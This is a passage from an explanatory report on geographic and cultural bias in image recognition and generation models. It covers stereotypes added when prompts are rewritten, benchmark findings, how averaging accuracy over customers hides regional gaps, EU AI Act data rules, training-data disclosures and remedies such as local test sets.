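| India | kurta (a long shirt) | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| United States | suburban | 1.8% | 12.9% |

The flattening score for the pictures rose for all four countries with both models. The largest increases were for the United Kingdom, at 52% with Flux and 34% with SDXL.

The markedness of the pictures mostly rose too, but with Flux it rose most for the United States. That measure probably increases with any extra detail, cultural or not, so the word counts are more convincing.

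Stereotypes appeared even when the prompts were not rewritten. Pictures of India made from the original prompts contained bindis (forehead marks), dhotis (wrapped garments) and curry. With SDXL, rewriting removed one unflattering detail. The word "unpaved" appeared in 6.7% of the descriptions of Indian pictures before rewriting and in none afterwards, while marigolds became more distinctive. Across the three commercial systems, on average, only 33–46% of the most distinctive words for the pictures were also among the most distinctive in the rewritten prompts. The image models presumably introduced many of the others.

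The researchers added a smaller test for Switzerland to separate the effect of rewriting a prompt from the effect of changing its language. They compared pictures generated from prompts in German, French or Italian, from English prompts with "in Switzerland" added, and from rewritten versions of those English prompts. Rewriting brought in words such as "fondue" and "lederhosen", though lederhosen are better known from Bavaria and Austria. Changing only the language mostly brought in words with no obvious link to Switzerland, such as "billboard" and "stovetop".

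The researchers didn't remove pictures where the model had misinterpreted the German, French or Italian prompts, which could make the effect of language look larger than it is. The causal evidence is good evidence that rewriting can create stereotypes, but it covers only five countries and one rewriting model, and it doesn't show what share of stereotypes comes from rewriting in every system.

### How rich or poor a country looks

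Image models are also biased when nobody rewrites the prompt. In *GeoDiv* (2026), Basu, Singh and colleagues tested three versions of Stable Diffusion and another open model, FLUX.1, with prompts such as "a photo of a house in Nigeria". They generated 250 pictures per model for each of ten things in each of 16 countries, or 160,000 in total.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated every picture for affluence, from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxury), and for maintenance, from 1 (severely damaged) to 5 (excellent). India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest, with averages of 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for maintenance. Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom looked richest, at 3.53 and 4.30. Roads were dirt or gravel in 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria and paved in 85% of the pictures of cars in the United States.

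Nigeria is much poorer than Japan, so a fair generator would also produce a gap between them, and the averages don't show how large it should be. Gemini's ratings matched those of local people fairly well, with correlations of 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance. But the researchers couldn't find enough raters in Nigeria, one of the countries where local ratings would have been most useful.

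*GeoDiv* also measures variety. Language models write questions about each thing, such as whether a house has a flat or sloped roof, and Gemini answers them for every picture. The score for each question is:

diversity = (exp(H) − 1) / (n − 1), where H = −Σ p log p

Here n is the number of possible answers and p is the share of pictures with each answer. With four possible answers, the score is 0 if every picture has the same answer, 0.33 if the pictures split evenly between two, and 1 if they split evenly among all four.

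Generated pictures scored an average of 0.44 for objects and 0.31 for backgrounds, compared with 0.60 and 0.42 for the real photographs in GeoDE. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures, 99% of Egyptian houses were stone and 88% of British houses were brick.

Newer models did not produce more varied images. The variety score for the objects themselves fell from 0.51 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 0.40 in version 3.5. FLUX.1 made almost everything look clean and well kept, with an average maintenance rating of 4.73. This reduced the contrast between rich and poor countries, mainly because the model left out worn or damaged things everywhere.

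India ranked last and Egypt first when the researchers combined all their diversity scores. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan were also near the bottom, so a large share of the training data doesn't guarantee varied pictures.

### Realistic pictures with little variety

A fairer test of a generator is to compare its pictures with the ones it was trained on. Basu and colleagues, who had traced dataset captions to countries, did this with Stable Diffusion v1.3. It is an early version, but its developers trained it only on LAION pictures with English captions, so the researchers knew where its training pictures came from. They generated 250 pictures for each combination of thing and country and compared them with real pictures from the dataset.

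They used two measures, precision and recall. For both, software turns every picture into an embedding, which is like a point on a map. For precision, the software draws a circle around each real picture, just large enough to reach one of its nearest neighbours among the real pictures. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one circle. For recall, the software draws the circles around the generated pictures instead and calculates the share of real pictures that fall inside at least one.

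Suppose the real pictures of cars in a country include taxis, new family cars, lorries and old hatchbacks, and the generator makes only old hatchbacks. Precision could be close to 100%, because every generated car resembles a real one, but recall would be low, because most of the real cars resemble none of the generated ones.

Stable Diffusion v1.3 had moderate to high precision and almost no recall on every continent. The real pictures were on average 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones, as measured by the Vendi score. The generated cars for India looked old and battered, while the real pictures showed many kinds of car. This comparison is stronger evidence of stereotyping than an affluence score because it uses the model's own training data.

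However, the near-zero recall probably exaggerates the problem. If the generated pictures are nearly identical, their circles are tiny, and even a fairly similar real picture can fall outside them. Many of the generated pictures were also close-ups, while the web pictures showed things in their surroundings.

An earlier study, *DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023), found much the same thing using a related measure called coverage, the share of circles around real pictures that contain at least one generated picture. It compared pictures from five generators with real ones from GeoDE and Dollar Street. Generated pictures for Africa and West Asia were less realistic and less varied than those for Europe, and naming a place in the prompt could reduce variety. A newer version of Stable Diffusion also did worse than an older one.

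### Asking people whether the pictures look like home

In the 2023 survey of 27 countries, naming the country in the prompt raised the average score from 2.39 to 3.49, and the score rose in every country. The increase was larger for DALL-E 2 (1.44 points) than for Stable Diffusion (0.75). Basu and colleagues also tested whether CLIP could replace the survey by using it to choose which of two pictures better matched a country. CLIP's choices agreed with people's 52.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

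People don't always agree with one another either. In *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) showed real and generated pictures of six things, including cars, cooking pots and shopfronts, to groups of 15 to 25 people in each of Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. They collected more than 65,000 judgements.

Outsiders were often more willing than locals to accept a stereotype. They tended to see rural scenes with basic infrastructure as representative of Africa and Southeast Asia, while people who lived there often didn't. Locals were more likely to accept pictures with few signs of the region, such as a plain bag. Some participants said they had checked Google Images, so the skew in search results may have affected their answers.

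CLIP made mistakes similar to those of the outsiders. When scoring how well pictures matched a region, it could rate generated pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia, many of them stereotyped, 2 to 5 points higher than real photographs. A developer who used that score to choose between models could choose the one that produces more stereotyped pictures.

In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) used four generators to produce 3,637 pictures from 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries. Three people who had grown up in the country shown rated each picture.

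The pictures failed to meet expectations 44% of the time. Of these failures, 68% involved something stated in the prompt and 49% something only implied; some involved both. A picture of a Hindu wedding, for example, might show the bride and groom but leave out the sacred fire or the priest. Raters reported stereotypes most often for Asian countries, particularly Japan and Iran. Raters agreed only modestly on how well a picture fitted its prompt, scoring 0.32 where 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic measures matched the raters' judgements poorly.

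More specific questions may help. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes lists of details that a correct picture of an object should have. The list for the mridangam, a South Indian drum, includes the black circle on the drumhead, which was missing from all the pictures by DALL-E 3, Flux.1 and Stable Diffusion. When an AI model applied the lists to 300 pictures of six kinds of object, its judgments matched people's for 78–88% of them. For five of the six objects, it tended to accept pictures that people had rejected.

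### Local detail or stereotype

Companies could reply that people who name a country want the picture to look like that country. The survey results support this, since naming the country raised scores everywhere. Rewriting a prompt could also add details it implies, such as the fire at a Hindu wedding, which someone unfamiliar with the ceremony might not know to ask for. If companies removed all local detail, the pictures might return to the American-looking default.

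Local detail helps when it fits the scene. Fondue makes sense in a picture of dinner in Switzerland, but not in a picture of a Swiss police station. The koala beside the Australian politician appears only because the prompt includes the word "Australia", and it makes the picture less useful to anyone writing about Australian politics.

A suitable detail can become a stereotype through repetition. Finland has plenty of snow, so one picture of a snowy street is accurate, but if most pictures of Finland show snow, they leave out the summer. A single picture can't show this pattern, so it helps to measure spread and recall over a whole set.

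Scoring accuracy and exaggeration separately also helps. *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (2026) rates how well a picture shows the scene as it would typically appear in the country, and separately rates how exaggerated its clothes, objects and background are. A single overall rating can hide exaggeration. In the ratings that Nayak and colleagues collected, the overall score correlated at 0.68 with how well the picture fitted the prompt, but at only −0.21 with the presence of stereotypes. Training a generator on overall ratings would therefore do little to discourage stereotypes.

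Users sometimes want the cliché. A travel agent making a poster for Lapland will probably want snow. But someone illustrating a leaflet about Finnish taxes may have to ask for a picture without snow, and usually can't see the rewritten prompt that added it.

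## Selling one image model in many countries

When a company sells the same image model in several countries, the model's training pictures will suit some customers better than others. How much that matters depends on what the model is used for. A mistake that annoys a shopper could seriously mislead someone who can't see the picture.

### Where mistakes matter

In product search, a customer photographs something and a shop's software finds similar goods. All six recognisers in the 2019 Dollar Street test labelled soap in a Nepalese home as food, so a shop using one of them might offer bread to a customer who photographed that soap. She would see the mistake and could type "soap" instead. A seller could lose more, because if a shop files his soap under food, buyers may not find it and he may not notice the error. Both harms are inferred from the test, which involved no shoppers.

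Blind people who use an app to describe photographs can't check its answer by looking, so labelling a bar of soap "cheese" is a much worse error for them than for sighted users. A description can also leave out the main subject of a picture. *Introducing the Inclusive Images Competition* (Doshi, 2018) shows four wedding photographs donated by Google employees, with labels from a classifier trained on Open Images. The classifier did not properly apply wedding labels to traditions from different parts of the world. MIT Technology Review's *AI has a culturally biased worldview* gives the example of a standard recogniser that can identify a bride in a white dress but not a bride in a sari. An app built on such a model might describe the guests and their clothes without mentioning the wedding. The harm to blind users is also an inference, since the tests didn't involve them.

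Content moderation affects people who never chose to use the model. DW's figures suggest that if a platform hid every picture that Google's image-checking software rated as likely to be "racy", the share hidden would be about ten times as high for pictures of Brazilian and Dominican women as for pictures of American women. DW measured ratings rather than removals, so the harm to the women in the pictures is an inference, though a reasonable one.

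In advertising, the risk is that a picture will look wrong to the people it is meant to attract. When commercial systems rewrote prompts about Finland, they added winter words even to prompts about advertising. Staff in Helsinki would probably notice snow in a summer campaign. An agency abroad might miss it, since outsiders are often more willing than locals to accept a stereotyped picture. Neither finding shows how customers react, so any loss of sales is also an inference.

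### How the mix of customers changes the average

A company that reports one accuracy figure for all its customers can hide large differences in accuracy between them. In a made-up example, a recogniser is right 90% of the time in region A and 75% in region B.

| Invented example | Region A | Region B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fifths of users in A | 0.8 × 90% = 72% | 0.2 × 75% = 15% | 87% |
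| Four fifths of users in B | 0.2 × 90% = 18% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% | 78% |

The model is the same in both rows. In general, if s is the share of users in region A, and a and b are the two accuracies:

overall accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b

The average falls by 1.5 points for every 10% of users who are in B instead of A. This assumes that users in both regions send equal numbers of pictures.

The average can fall while the model improves in both regions. If the company raises accuracy by 2 points in each, but half its users are now in B, the overall figure is 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 77% = 84.5%, down from 87% when most of its users were in A.

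The average also gives the company little reason to improve accuracy in region B while it has few customers there. Raising B's accuracy from 75% to 80% adds only 1 point to the overall figure when a fifth of users are in B, but 4 points when four fifths are. In the first case, users in B send 20% of the pictures but get 38% of the mistakes. A buyer in region B should therefore ask for the region's own figure of 75%, because the 87% average is based mostly on pictures from users elsewhere.

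A regional figure is also an average. B's 75% could combine 85% in richer homes with 65% in poorer ones, and the Dollar Street results suggest such a gap is likely.

### What Article 10 requires

The European Union's AI Act has a rule about where a system is used, but only for high-risk systems, which are those the law treats as a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires the data for these systems to take into account features particular to the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting of use, "to the extent required by the intended purpose". Other paragraphs require the data to be sufficiently representative, and require companies to look for possible biases and identify gaps.

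Suppose a company trains a model on American faces to detect anger in concert crowds, then sells cameras that use it to a stadium in Athens. The company would have to consider whether Greek crowds express anger differently. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list such cameras as high-risk and note that the expression of emotions varies considerably across cultures.

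The company could protect itself by training and testing the cameras on Greek crowds. The European Commission's *Article 42* presumes that a system complies with paragraph 4 if it was trained and tested on data that reflects the setting where it will be used. Neither article sets a minimum number of local pictures or a maximum gap in accuracy between regions.

Article 10 requires data to suit the place where a system will be used. A face recogniser trained only on pictures from Denmark could meet paragraph 4 if the company sold it only for use there. This standard makes sense for a stadium camera, but it does nothing to make large training collections more representative of the world.

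### Which image systems it covers

Statewatch's *Annex I*, a civil liberties group's copy of the law's list, includes biometric systems that identify people remotely, sort them by sensitive characteristics such as ethnic origin, or infer their emotions. Other uses on the list, such as detecting prohibited behaviour by students, can also involve cameras. A second route covers AI in products that already have safety rules. The National Law Review's examples include medical devices and machinery. Software that examines photographs of skin could therefore fall under Article 10 if it is part of a medical device.

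The list of uses is exhaustive and does not include product search, photo description or advertising pictures. The draft guidelines also give the example of a content moderation tool, which isn't high-risk biometric categorisation because it sorts content without using biometric data. A system that infers a customer's gender to personalise advertising is outside the category too, because gender is not one of its protected characteristics.

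The biometric rules cover faces, voices and ways of walking, but much of the cultural skew in image models concerns clothes, homes and household objects. The European Commission's draft guidelines exclude sorting people by scarves, hats or crosses from biometric categorisation. The Commission also gives the example of police software that follows a suspect between cameras by clothing colour and body outline. This software is not classed as high-risk on the grounds of biometric identification, although a recogniser trained mostly on Western pictures might make mistakes with unfamiliar clothing.

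A company can exempt a system on the EU AI Act's high-risk list if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. According to the copy of Article 1 published by ETO, an American project that collects AI laws, the Act applies to systems sold or used in the Union. So a French company that sells an image recogniser only in Nigeria appears to have no duty under Article 10 to include Nigerian pictures.

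### When it applies

The 2026 amendment delayed these rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses (originally 2 August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. A system that meets an official European standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. A company preparing for Article 10 therefore has no finished European standard for showing that its pictures suit the place where its system will be used.

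### What developers disclose

A different rule requires developers of general-purpose models, including many image generators, to publish a summary of their training data. The EU has been able to enforce it since August 2026. In its template for the summary, the European Commission (2025) asks about "national/regional or demographic specificities", but only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. A developer that has never counted its pictures by country can therefore leave this out.

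Three summaries cover image generators: Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026), Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) and Bria's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a model that takes in images and produces text.

| Model | Training images | Language of the text | Information about places |
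|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5 (Microsoft) | Over 1 billion | English | Prominent country domains, without shares |
| FLUX 3 (Black Forest Labs) | Over 1 billion | Multilingual, with strong English coverage | None |
| FIBO (Bria) | 479 million | English captions | "Diverse representation", without figures |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Over 1 billion | Multilingual, with strong English coverage | "Broad" geographic coverage as an aim |

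Microsoft gives the most detail, naming web domains from ten countries, including Japan, Germany, Russia, China and Brazil, as prominent among the sites it crawled. None of the ten is in Africa or South Asia, though the list gives examples and may not be complete. Microsoft doesn't give each country's share of the pictures, so a buyer in India can't tell whether Indian sites supplied 5% of them or 0.05%. Domains are also only a rough guide to where sites are based, because many sites use .com regardless of country.

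Bria says its partners around the world ensure diverse coverage, but this claim is harder to assess. The company licenses all its images, partly from established image banks, which have their own skew, as Getty's mostly white "happy family" pictures showed.

A summary can get a good grade for openness without covering geography. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review by the Irish research group AIAL, gives FIBO's summary an A+ for usefulness and the one for Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 a D+, although Microsoft's has more information about places. AIAL found 80 summaries and listed 46 models, including Google's Imagen 4 Fast, that seemed to need one but for which it could find none.

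A buyer would learn more from test results than from a description of the data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports how often its safety system fails on prompts designed to produce harmful pictures. The card breaks down the larger set of results into nine categories, such as violence and hate, but not by language or region. Across all categories, 1.09% of the prompts to one version produced a harmful picture that the system failed to block. That figure could be an average of very different rates for English and Hindi prompts.

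Reporting an image model's results by region is practical. Meta's DINOv3 paper gives accuracy by region and income, and Google's SigLIP 2 paper also compares regions and income groups. Both papers describe research models, but the same kind of table would be useful in the documents customers read before buying a product.

### The Inclusive Images challenge

In 2018, Google ran the Inclusive Images challenge to get researchers to work on this problem. Entrants trained image-recognition models on Open Images, whose pictures come mostly from North America and Western Europe. Google then tested the models on photographs from other parts of the world, which volunteers had taken of their surroundings and contributed through its Crowdsource app.

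The challenge had two test sets with different mixes of places, and Google kept both mixes secret. An entrant who tuned a model to the first set could therefore still do badly on the second. According to MIT Technology Review, more than 100 participants submitted entries.

*The Inclusive Images Competition* (Sculley, Ivanov and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest meant to encourage methods that work for places and cultures that are rare or missing in the training data. Such methods would be valuable because a company can't collect pictures of everything. A better method might stop a recogniser from depending on a tiled bathroom to identify a toothbrush, but it can't teach the recogniser the name of an object that never appears in its training data.

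Google also worked on the data. In December 2018, it announced the release of more than 478,000 images donated by app users around the world, about 5% as many as the original 9 million (Batra and Barnes, 2018, *Adding Diversity to Images with Open Images Extended*). The new images increased the Indian subcontinent's representation in Open Images by an estimated 250%, to 3.5 times its earlier level. If India's 2% share of the located images had grown that much, it would still have reached only 7%, well below India's share of the world's population.

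The secret test sets are probably the most useful part of the challenge for buyers. A hospital or shop in Kenya could keep its own set of local photographs and test each model on them before signing a contract.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local test set | About $1 a photograph, plus staff time | Finds a gap but doesn't close it |
| Collecting pictures through queries in many languages | Translation and checking | More varied pictures, mainly of things people put online |
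| Regional fine-tuning | Local pictures and an extra model to maintain | Could narrow a local gap, with possible losses elsewhere |
| Showing the rewritten prompt | Small, because the text already exists | Lets users remove clichés added by rewriting |
| Choice of local or worldwide results | Changes to ranking and the search page | Helps where there are enough local pages |

A local test set is the cheapest way to find out whether a recogniser has a problem in a particular country. At GeoDE's price of $1.08 a photograph, 1,000 photographs would cost $1,080. If the recogniser was right on 75% of them, the margin of error would be about 2.7 points either way, small enough to detect a gap of 15 points. But the photographs have to resemble the ones customers will take. Photographs taken in well-lit homes in Nairobi would be a poor test of the recogniser's accuracy in a village without electricity.

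Searching in many languages can collect far more pictures for the same money. The best evidence of how well this would work comes from experiments that trained models on multilingual web data, although the researchers scraped captions instead of sending queries. In those experiments, accuracy rose much more for landmarks than for household objects, so multilingual queries would suit a travel app better than a shop that sells stoves.

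Regional fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on pictures from one place. Late training can undo earlier gains, as Pouget and colleagues found when they used English data for the last part of a model's training. A version tuned for Kenya might get worse at recognising things in Canada, which matters little if only Kenyans use it. The comparison is loose, because that experiment used billions of image-text pairs and regional fine-tuning might use only thousands.

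The cost per customer is also much higher in small markets. At GeoDE's price, 100,000 local photographs would cost $108,000, which is about one cent per customer in a market of 10 million customers and nearly $11 per customer in a market of 10,000. A company that looks only at its own sales will therefore tend to serve large countries first, and small ones may need a shared collection paid for by governments or charities.

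Companies that run image generators could easily show users the rewritten prompt, since some already return it to programmers. A user could then delete an unwanted word such as "snowy" and try again. This benefit is inferred, because Urman and colleagues measured what rewriting adds but not whether people would edit the result. Editing the prompt would also help only users who recognise a cliché, and it would leave the image model's own stereotypes in place.

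Letting people choose local or worldwide search results to suit their purpose would settle much of the dispute over relevance. Judging by Magno and colleagues' searches, which were limited to each country's own sites, the local setting would make a difference. The worldwide setting would be harder to build, because the search company would have to decide how much weight to give each country.

### Consent, payment and privacy

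Closing the gaps in training data requires more pictures from poorer regions, which raises the question of what the people there get in return. Google's volunteers donated their photographs. Buying the same number at GeoDE's price would have cost about $516,000, a small sum for a company of Google's size. The volunteers did choose to take part, whereas people whose photographs a company scrapes from the web usually have no say.

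Bria instead makes recurring payments to licensors, based on its measure of how much each licensor's pictures contribute to the images its customers generate. This is fairer than a single small fee, but it could reproduce the skew. If few customers ask for pictures of Ghana, Ghanaian photographs will contribute and earn little, so image banks will have less reason to collect them.

Companies can also train their models on pictures that customers upload. Black Forest Labs and OpenAI say they may train on some user data unless the user opts out. As sales in a country grow, these uploads could supply the everyday local photographs that the web lacks. But people can only opt out if they know about the setting and understand it, which is harder if the company explains it poorly in their language.

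Privacy is a concern because the most useful pictures show the inside of people's homes. A family living in one room can't easily keep its beds, medicines or children out of the frame. The person holding the phone can consent to sharing the picture, but not on behalf of a neighbour who appears in it. Bria requires its licensors to have releases from identifiable people and for identifiable property, which protects the people pictured but probably also excludes many informal pictures. Google released its donated images under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, so a donor who changes their mind can't recall the copies.

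These objections apply less strongly to local test sets. A company needs about a thousand photographs instead of hundreds of thousands, so it can afford to pay people properly and ask everyone pictured for consent. It also doesn't need to publish the photographs, and can delete one if a contributor changes their mind.
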